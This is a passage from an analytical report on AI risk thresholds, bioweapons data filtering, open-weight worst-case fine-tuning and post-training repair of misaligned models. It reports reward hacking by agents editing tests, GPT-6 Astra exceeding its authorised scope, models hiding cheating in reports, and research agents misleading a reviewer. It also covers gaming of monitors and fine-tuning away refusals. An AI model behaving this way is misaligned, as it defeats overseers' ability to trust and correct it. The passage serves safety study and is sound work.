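Some thresholds add further delay because they depend on a sustained trend. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one way to reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. After three months, the company would already have made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The other test for this threshold, a research agent better than any human scientist, could give an earlier warning.

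Anthropic addresses the delay by letting forecasts count toward its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also cross it without such a model, if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing on 10 November, based on what it expects from future models. The system card for its newest released model, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the system card's finding is about that model alone, while the filing's is about where the research is heading.

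Acting on a forecast can save months, but outsiders may be unable to check the forecast. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR lists forecasts among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

Most of these thresholds are levels of capability, although risk also depends on the model's propensities, its safeguards, who can use it, and conditions in the outside world. A model's hacking skill, for example, becomes less dangerous when companies patch their systems and more dangerous when more criminals start using language models. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend watching external indicators, such as the use of language models in cybercrime, alongside test scores.

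Other developers can also change the risk, and with it the action a finding requires, even if the assessed model and its scores stay the same. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, the *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and remain more protective than the rival.

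Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with new kinds of weapons against the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline captures the total increase in help across releases, even when each model adds too little to look dangerous compared with the one before. Over time, though, it becomes a worse guide to what one more release would add, because attackers may already have other models that give the same help.

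A general measure of capability is even further from risk. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to set common benchmarks with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. In symbols, if the model gave the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, its perplexity is (*p*<sub>1</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the idea is the same.)

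A fall in perplexity could be a sensible signal to run more tests, but it doesn't show whether a model can attack a power station. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

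As well as using perplexity, OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show, at the first threshold, that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. In Campos and colleagues' terms, perplexity would be part of the risk indicator and monitoring would supply the control indicator. The proposal still lacks a published estimate of how good the monitoring must be at a given perplexity to keep the risk within a stated tolerance.

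### The dispute over fixed thresholds

The main reason to set a threshold early is that people make worse safety decisions when a release is due. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the work before the final training run, partly to avoid this pressure. This works only if developers can name the danger in advance, measure when a model reaches it, and take the promised action when it does. Critics dispute all three premises, and some of the best evidence against those premises comes from developers.

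#### Naming the danger

Biological weapons are the best example of why it helps to name a danger in advance. Anthropic's original 2023 policy listed help with dangerous weapons as a concern, and in May 2025 the company activated the matching protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had less success with more distant dangers, and deliberately left ASL-4 and later levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Language models were mostly chat interfaces in 2023 and can now browse the web, run code and operate computers.

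A well-known danger can still arise in a new way. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, which lets a model take in a lot of material while in use. An assessor who checks only what a model learned in training could miss biological knowledge it picks up later from documents in the prompt. Campos and colleagues propose letting testers search for problems without a fixed list of categories, then revising the thresholds if they find something new. This is sensible, but the more often a developer revises a threshold, the less it can rely on having fixed it in advance. OpenAI's commitment to halt at Critical until it had specified safeguards handles part of this problem better. It requires an action even though nobody yet knows what the right safeguards are, provided that OpenAI keeps to it.

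#### Measuring it

Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

The result was closer for AI research. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration in AI progress below the factor of two that its threshold requires. METR reviewed the unredacted version, and Zinner reports that it calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The estimate's margin of error is almost certainly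 larger than 0.03, so it can't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has introduced safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, and OpenAI has treated models as having crossed one when it couldn't rule that out. In effect, this lowers the trigger to the point where tests can no longer show that a model is safe. Developers who want to advance further before having to act then have a reason to build better tests.

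This is a good answer when the required action is a filter or stricter security. It is less convincing when the action is a halt, because a company will find it harder to justify stopping a large project over inconclusive test results. It also doesn't help much with persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

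#### Keeping the promise

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with company plans and industry recommendations. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who described the new version as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

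In an earlier and much smaller revision, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but it relaxed the standard shortly before activating ASL-3 that same month.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite only when Astra was close to that level, then rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, apparently before finishing the new version. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a second model followed in November. This suggests that OpenAI was still working out the requirements when it already had a model that needed them. It doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the danger, since the company set out safeguards for critical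 capabilities when it rated Astra.

A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 ought to change, so revising a policy isn't in itself evidence of bad faith. A revision is more worrying when it loosens a requirement that is about to become burdensome, because the developer set the threshold early to prevent that kind of loosening.

Anthropic argues in its defence that the total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. A single company may also be unable to provide some safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be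 easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic also argues that thresholds have had some effect, since the ASL-3 requirement pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biology and chemistry, and other companies adopted similar policies. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, responded to Calvin by listing costly steps the company had taken, including aggressive biology filtering and delaying its Mythos model.

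Anthropic now relies partly on public goals that it grades itself. It reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026, almost three months early, it completed a goal to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its outside bug hunters combined. The goal covered only its filters for chemical and biological weapons, but the early completion suggests that a public target can speed up safety work without a binding promise. It doesn't show what the company would do if a target required it to stop.

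The defence explains why a company might drop a burdensome promise, but accepting it means granting much of the critics' point. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirement at what it calls reasonable cost, then changed the policy before it reached levels that it might have been unable to meet alone. When it declared its AI research threshold met in November, it was still "evaluating the implications". Its plans for that threshold include ambitious security research and logging all critical development work, but no halt. This limited evidence suggests that a threshold a company sets for itself works fairly well for safeguards that are practical to implement, but is much less dependable as a reason to stop. Both companies have nevertheless paused or delayed work at their own discretion.

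OpenAI and Anthropic now favour rules that would also bind their rivals. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, but its proposal doesn't specify how they would be enforced. Amodei published his own proposals the same day. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, they would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. A law like that would make it harder for a company to drop a requirement that became burdensome. Regulators would still need a way to decide cases like METR's 1.97.

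## How findings change the training of a model

The stage of training determines how a finding can change a model. In pre-training, a finding of dangerous capability can lead the developer to remove hazardous material from the data. In post-training, a finding about propensity can lead the developer to change the rewards and practice tasks.

### How to build a data filter

Suppose assessors find that a model can explain how to make a virus spread more easily. The developer can try to keep the next model from learning this by removing the relevant documents from its training data. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to filter them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter in much more detail than AI companies give about theirs.

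The researchers needed examples of text for the filter to remove. As a fairly harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge, they used 24,453 papers on subjects, such as virology, that have both peaceful and harmful uses. They also collected general biology papers as examples of text to keep. A filter that had seen only journal papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms.

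The first stage of the filter is a blocklist. A language model picked out technical terms from the hazardous papers, and the researchers dropped those too common in ordinary biology, leaving 6,178 terms. Any document with at least two of these terms went on to a second stage. About 92% of the pre-training documents had fewer than two and stayed in the data with no further checks, so the method takes little compute.

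In the second stage, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents estimated the probability that each passage was hazardous. The filter removed a document if any passage scored above a cut-off, which O'Brien and colleagues set at about 1%. At that level, it removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of pre-training, compared with 2% at a cut-off of 50%.

The developer then tests the filter on labelled documents that were not used to build it. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. In the harder of two tests, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on the open web must be much lower, because hazardous documents are far rarer there than in the test set, where they made up more than a third of the documents. If one web document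 in a hundred were hazardous, a blocklist that removed 8.4% of all documents would discard at least seven harmless documents for each hazardous one.

These figures describe only the filter. To find out how filtering affects a model, the developer has to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compare them.

### Two experiments with filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). For the models trained on filtered data, they added text to make up for what the filter removed.

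The standard test of biothreat knowledge, WMDP-Bio, offers four answers to each question, and always picking the longest one scores 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, so the researchers removed those 405 before testing the models. They also ran a second version that never showed the model the options together and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

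| Filter | Biothreat test, options shown | Biothreat test, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the second stage added in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. When they could see the options, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of that may be skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. The apparent improvement in two rows comes mostly from one reading test, so it isn't evidence that filtering makes models smarter.

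The more important result is that filtering resists tampering. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers themselves for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Filtering held up more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pre-training, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid it, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge.

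Ten thousand steps takes little computation, about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would have more trouble getting good data, because the dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. They also found that it was easier to get around the filter by putting a passage containing the answer in the prompt, which the filtered models used without trouble. Circuit breaking made that harder, so it works well alongside filtering, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with documents supplied in the prompt.

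The second experiment comes from Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared six kinds of classifier, from a search for the names of dangerous substances to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones.

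The large model had the highest *F*<sub>1</sub> score on these invented documents, at 0.96. (*F*<sub>1</sub> is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and it is high only when both are high.) A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers tried using the small one to flag documents and the large one to check them. A model trained on the resulting data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier worked better alone, so a developer who had stopped after testing the classifiers would have chosen the wrong filter. The reason may be that real web pages differ from documents generated by a language model.

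With the small classifier, accuracy on questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Chen, Tucker and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 points of its 8.7-point lead over guessing. The calculation is fair, but a reader who sees only "33%" will probably imagine a larger drop than about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. Accuracy on tests of harmless knowledge didn't fall significantly. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

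Neither experiment used a very knowledgeable model. Both are good evidence that a filter can target a subject without damaging a model's other abilities, but they don't show how much a filter would reduce the abilities of a leading model in late 2026, which can infer some facts that were not in its training data.

### The cost in useful knowledge, and the work of 2026

The knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon overlaps with what a doctor or vaccine researcher needs. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "memory B cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so without a second filtering stage, it would remove a hospital leaflet that mentioned both. A general knowledge test could easily miss the resulting loss of medical knowledge.

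Removing passages instead of whole documents loses less training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label individual tokens. They either replace the unwanted ones with a placeholder or leave them in but don't train the model to predict them. Radford had good reason to suspect that small fragments of text matter, since GPT-2, an earlier model he worked on, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

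Rathi and Radford used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged biology less than filtering documents. It could also remove much more medical knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The gap grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so extending the trend to the biggest models is a guess.

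In the same experiments, the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This result eased a worry that a model might need to know about a danger to decline to discuss it.

Another approach is to work against the unwanted knowledge during pre-training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data and interleaved ordinary training steps, which improve text prediction, with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone. Training a model on false information seems less promising. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with altered biology papers and found no convincing benefit over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores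 on the biothreat tests.

Filtering also matters for models that don't read ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes training protein models of several sizes, with different amounts of filtering, to measure the computing power needed to restore the abilities lost to filtering. It cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2, a DNA model, on the viral genomes its developers left out of its training data can improve some of its dual-use abilities.

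Another objection to filtering training data is that the same methods could be used for political censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a keyword filter can remove a historical event as easily as a virus, and that a classifier can remove a viewpoint. If someone filters a public dataset, every model trained on it may lack the removed material without its developer knowing. This objection seems right, although a government that wants to censor a model could think of deleting documents without help from biosecurity researchers. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pre-training. Publishing the subjects a filter covers and the share of data it removes would let outsiders check for censorship without helping attackers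 much.

Filtering training data works less well on propensities than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be rude or compliant can arise without any particular document. If so, a developer who finds that a model cheats or oversteps its instructions has to rely mainly on post-training to correct it.

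### Repairing rewards and practice tasks

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever scores well, including things the developer didn't intend. Suppose a coding agent earns a point when its program passes a set of tests, and assessors find that it sometimes edits the tests. The model may well have learned to do this because it earned points. The developer can fix the environment by running the final tests on a clean copy that the agent can't reach, and fix the reward by deducting points for tampering. It should also look for practice tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, because the model can only score on those by cheating.

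A similar fix applies to an agent that exceeds its authorised scope, as GPT-6 Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Suppose the agent completes a task with probability *p* if it stays within its scope and *q* if it goes outside. It earns one point for completing the task. The developer detects a violation with probability *d* and deducts *c* points for each one detected. Going outside earns more points on average when *q* − *dc* is greater than *p*, so *c* must be larger than (*q* − *p*)/*d* for staying within scope to score higher.

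If an agent earns one point per success, and succeeds half the time within its scope and 90% of the time outside it, a developer who catches 80% of violations can deter them with any penalty above half a point. A developer who catches only 10% needs a penalty above four points. With a penalty that large, the agent learns to avoid useful actions whenever the detector wrongly flags them. Violations that are hard to detect also still earn more reward than staying within scope, so the agent may learn to hide them. Improving detection is therefore usually better than raising the penalty.

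The developer could instead block every route out of the practice environment, which reduces *q* to zero. That contains the agent but doesn't teach it restraint, so some tasks need a decoy, such as a second server inside the sandbox that would make the job easier but isn't authorised by the instructions. The instructions should also vary. Astra went out of scope much less often when told that anything unlisted was off limits, so a model trained only with that instruction might behave well only when given it. Other tasks should authorise broad access, or the agent may learn to refuse ordinary work.

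Training for honesty requires a way to distinguish a lie from a mistake. The developer can ask a neutral question to learn what the model takes to be true, then ask again in a situation where a false answer would be convenient. If the answer changes, that is some evidence of dishonesty, while a consistent wrong answer is more likely to be ignorance. For agents, the simplest measure is to compare the agent's report with the record of its actions, and to score an admitted failure above a false claim of success. Few of the models that cheated in the Security Institute's cyber tests admitted it, which suggests that reducing cheating and making reports honest are separate tasks.

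Once the developer has trained on a test, a good score on it is weaker evidence, so the repaired model needs a different test.

### Automated researchers

Much of this repair work is trial and error, and Anthropic has tested whether AI can do it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested repairs for ten problems in small open-weight models with roughly two to seven billion parameters: deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

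For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, then described a training method and wrote the code for it. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The agents weren't allowed to use test data or to make the small model imitate a stronger one.

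A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A model that improves from *b* to *s* on a test with a maximum of 1 closes (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the gap, so going from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of it. The researchers combined three to five tests using the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* results), so that an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easy part of a problem. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

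Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on one test alone, the improvement didn't carry over. A developer who trains a model to fix a finding using only the test that produced it therefore risks an improvement that doesn't extend beyond that test.

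The methods were mostly familiar. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals were to train the model on its own better answers. An agent would adjust the model's internal activity while the model wrote, so that it stopped agreeing with the user's mistake, then train the model to give the improved answers without the adjustment.

#### The comparison with 28 people

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten problems, then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The participants averaged two and a half years in AI safety research, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

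The comparison between people and agents favored the agents. Each person submitted a method without seeing how it scored, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents needed only a small success to win. The paper acknowledges the unequal feedback and the exaggeration from picking the highest score, and doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison.

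Anthropic's summary says the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is an average across six people's proposals. The agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study supports the narrower claim that agents costing about $4 an hour can try many more methods than people paid $150 an hour, and that some of those methods are good. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help, which suggests that the number of attempts mattered more than the starting point.

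#### From small models to large ones

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best method, which used around 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The two scores come from the same kind of automated audit whose scores Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve, and they cover only the ten chosen problems, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. No one checked whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer may well do more of after making a repair.

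The agents also exploited gaps in their own reward. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. A developer could remove most of the incentive to resubmit by averaging the scores of several runs. Eight attempts involved misleading the reviewer about a banned plan, which is more worrying, although none of the eight reached the top three on a leaderboard.

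Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research will tend to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and could produce overconfident safety assessments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply that their research problems are safer to automate because fixed tests, not human impressions, decide whether a method works. That is reasonable, but it also means that the agents can only repair a problem that somebody has already found and measured well. As repair gets faster, assessment becomes the slower part of the work, which makes good assessment more valuable.

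### When the finding arrives

Correcting a model's behavior in post-training takes hours or weeks. Removing knowledge a model has already learned is much harder, so the timing of a capability finding can matter as much as its content.

| When the finding arrives | What the developer can still do to the model |
|---|---|
| Before pre-training, usually from tests of an earlier model | Filter all the data |
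| Partway through pre-training | Filter the data that remains |
| After pre-training but before release | Train it to refuse, try to suppress the knowledge, or start a new run |
| After release through an app or programming interface | The same, then replace the version in use |
| After release of the weights | Nothing to the copies that people have downloaded |

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the calculations needed for training. In practice, it ran on 80 chips for about a day and a half, while training one model took 128 chips about five days. By either measure, filtering took much less computing than training the model again. Retraining a leading model costs so much that the developer will be tempted to settle for a patch.

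Existing fixes for dangerous knowledge in a model are weak. Rathi and Radford note that even unlearning methods, which try to erase the knowledge instead of training the model to refuse, often fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. This may be tolerable for a model that stays on the developer's computers, because outsiders can't freely alter the weights and a filter on its outputs provides a second defence.

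Developers can't measure a model's capabilities before training it, so they have to decide what to filter based on earlier models and forecasts, and will sometimes remove harmless material. This is usually easier to correct than leaving harmful material in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let trusted users' models consult a database of dual-use documents, since filtered models can still use information they are given. That would give a vaccine laboratory most of what it needs. But a database probably wouldn't be enough to restore a broad understanding of virology, so mistakes are easier to correct with a narrow filter than with one that removes much of biology.

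Many developers end pre-training with a phase of higher-quality, more specialised text. If a finding arrives partway through pre-training, they could at least filter that text. It isn't clear how much this would achieve, because every filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on filtered data from the start.

### Open-weight models

After publishing a model's weights, a developer has almost no way to intervene. An attacker can remove the filters and train the model further, so tests of the release version reveal little about the worst that could happen.

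Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

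The researchers first fine-tuned the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its other abilities were not harmed. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts.

They then trained the model for each danger separately. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist datasets. Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols was its weakest skill, so they had another model insert errors into real protocols and rewarded gpt-oss for spotting them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

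The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at correcting protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High threshold. On tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach the company's High capability threshold, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after the company trained it as an attacker might. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well, and OpenAI released the weights.

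This was a much better assessment than counting refusals, and the comparison with rivals was conservative in one respect, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the other open models. But its answer to the first question is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and for open weights that estimate has to hold for as long as people keep copies. An attacker in late 2026 has better training methods and tools than OpenAI had in August 2025. The problem with the second question is that each new open model raises the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. A fixed baseline is meant to avoid this.

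OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was trained without that reduction, yet the two performed about equally well in biology once both no longer refused requests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a collection leaves plenty of documents from which to learn the same facts. It suggests that a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject has to remove nearly all the material about it.

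Even thorough filtering gives only limited protection once the weights are public, because an attacker can supply the missing documents. The developer therefore has to decide whether the model would be acceptable in the hands of someone who has removed every safeguard and trained it further. If not, the developer can retrain the model on filtered data and test it again, or keep the weights private. OpenAI's result was good enough that it didn't have to do either.

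## What happens when an evaluation is used to train the model

A developer usually learns about a fault from a test, and the same test is the most convenient material for correcting it. Suppose an agent abandons 40 of 200 tasks but claims to have finished them. The developer can reward it for admitting failure on those 40 tasks, then run the test again. The second score will almost certainly be better, but it is weaker evidence than the first because the agent was trained on some of the test's tasks. The amount of evidence lost depends on how the developer used the test.

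### Four ways to use a test

Training on the test items damages a test most. A model that has practised on the 200 tasks can learn to be honest on those and still lie on others, so a perfect score shows little more than that the training worked. Writing 200 new tasks helps, but not much if the same program writes them from the same template, because the model can learn to recognise the template.

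The developer could instead train on the general kind of failure, for example by rewarding honest reports in coding, research and office work. If the training tasks are very different from the test tasks, a better test score is fairly good evidence that the model has become more honest. The more similar the two sets of tasks are, the closer this comes to training on the test items.

Rewarding a model when a monitor finds no problems in its actions or written reasoning is riskier than training it on test items. The model earns the same reward for behaving well as for misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. A developer can write new test items fairly quickly, but it may be relying on that monitor to watch the model after release.

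Choosing the checkpoint with the best score is usually the mildest of the four practices. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and picking one doesn't teach the model anything. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* defends a similar practice with a calculation. Suppose a developer's training methods produce an aligned model 10% of the time, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass its test. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains a new one with another method until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failures during training, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, the chance probably stays at about 10%.

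The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The method works if nobody knows the sentence in advance, but not if a poster has advertised a large cash prize for translating it.

The calculation assumes the models are fresh, though, and checkpoints from one training run are closely related. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a run has a fault, which all 20 of its checkpoints share. A faulty checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing the test, and a sound one has a 95% chance. If faulty checkpoints pass or fail independently of each other, a faulty run produces at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. A checkpoint chosen because it passed then still has an 18% chance of having the fault, compared with under 3% if the developer had tested only one checkpoint and it had passed. The increase is smaller if checkpoints tend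 to pass and fail together, but the developer should at least report how many it tested.

### Why a later pass is weaker evidence

The argument against reusing a test for both training and assessment has four premises:

1. Training on a test raises the model's score on it.
2. The score can rise without the fault going away.
3. A faulty model is then more likely to pass than it was before.
4. A pass is evidence that a model is sound only to the extent that sound models pass more often than faulty ones.

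Passing an evaluation is weaker evidence after a model has been trained on it, because training can raise the score without removing the fault. Most of the disagreement is about how often this happens. If training removed the fault every time it raised the score, the test would be as reliable as before. Training may well have improved the model, but the developer is less able to tell from the test result.

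Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, and 200 of them have a fault. A faulty model passes the test 10% of the time, and a sound one passes 95% of the time. On average, 180 faulty models and 40 sound ones fail, so a model that fails has about an 82% chance (180 in 220) of having the fault.

The developer trains the 220 models that failed, which removes the fault from half of the faulty ones. That leaves 90 faulty models and 130 sound ones, so each has a 41% chance of being faulty before any new test. The training also teaches the remaining faulty models to pass the old test 80% of the time. If the developer runs that test again, an average of 72 faulty models and 123.5 sound ones will pass. The chance that a passing model is still faulty is 72 / 195.5, or 37%.

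Now suppose the developer has an equally good held-out test, which it has kept out of both training and model selection. Faulty models still pass this test only 10% of the time, so nine of them pass, along with the same 123.5 sound models. The chance that a passing model is faulty is therefore 9 / 132.5, or about 7%.

If *f* is the chance that a model is faulty after training, *a* is the pass rate of faulty models and *b* is the pass rate of sound ones, the chance that a passing model is faulty is *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*). In the table, *f* is always 41% and *b* is always 95%.

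| How often a faulty model passes after training | Chance of the fault after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% (held-out test) | 7% |
| 40% (test somewhat like the training tasks) | 23% |
| 80% (test used in training) | 37% |
| 95% (faulty models pass as often as sound ones) | 41% |

Most of the fall from 82% to 37% comes from the assumption that training cures half of the faulty models. Passing the old test accounts for only the last four points. A real developer doesn't know the cure rate, and the old test is a poor way to estimate it. If training cured 90% of the faulty models instead of half, the share of retrained models passing would rise only from 89% to 94% on the old test, but from 60% to 88% on the held-out test.

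### The anti-scheming study

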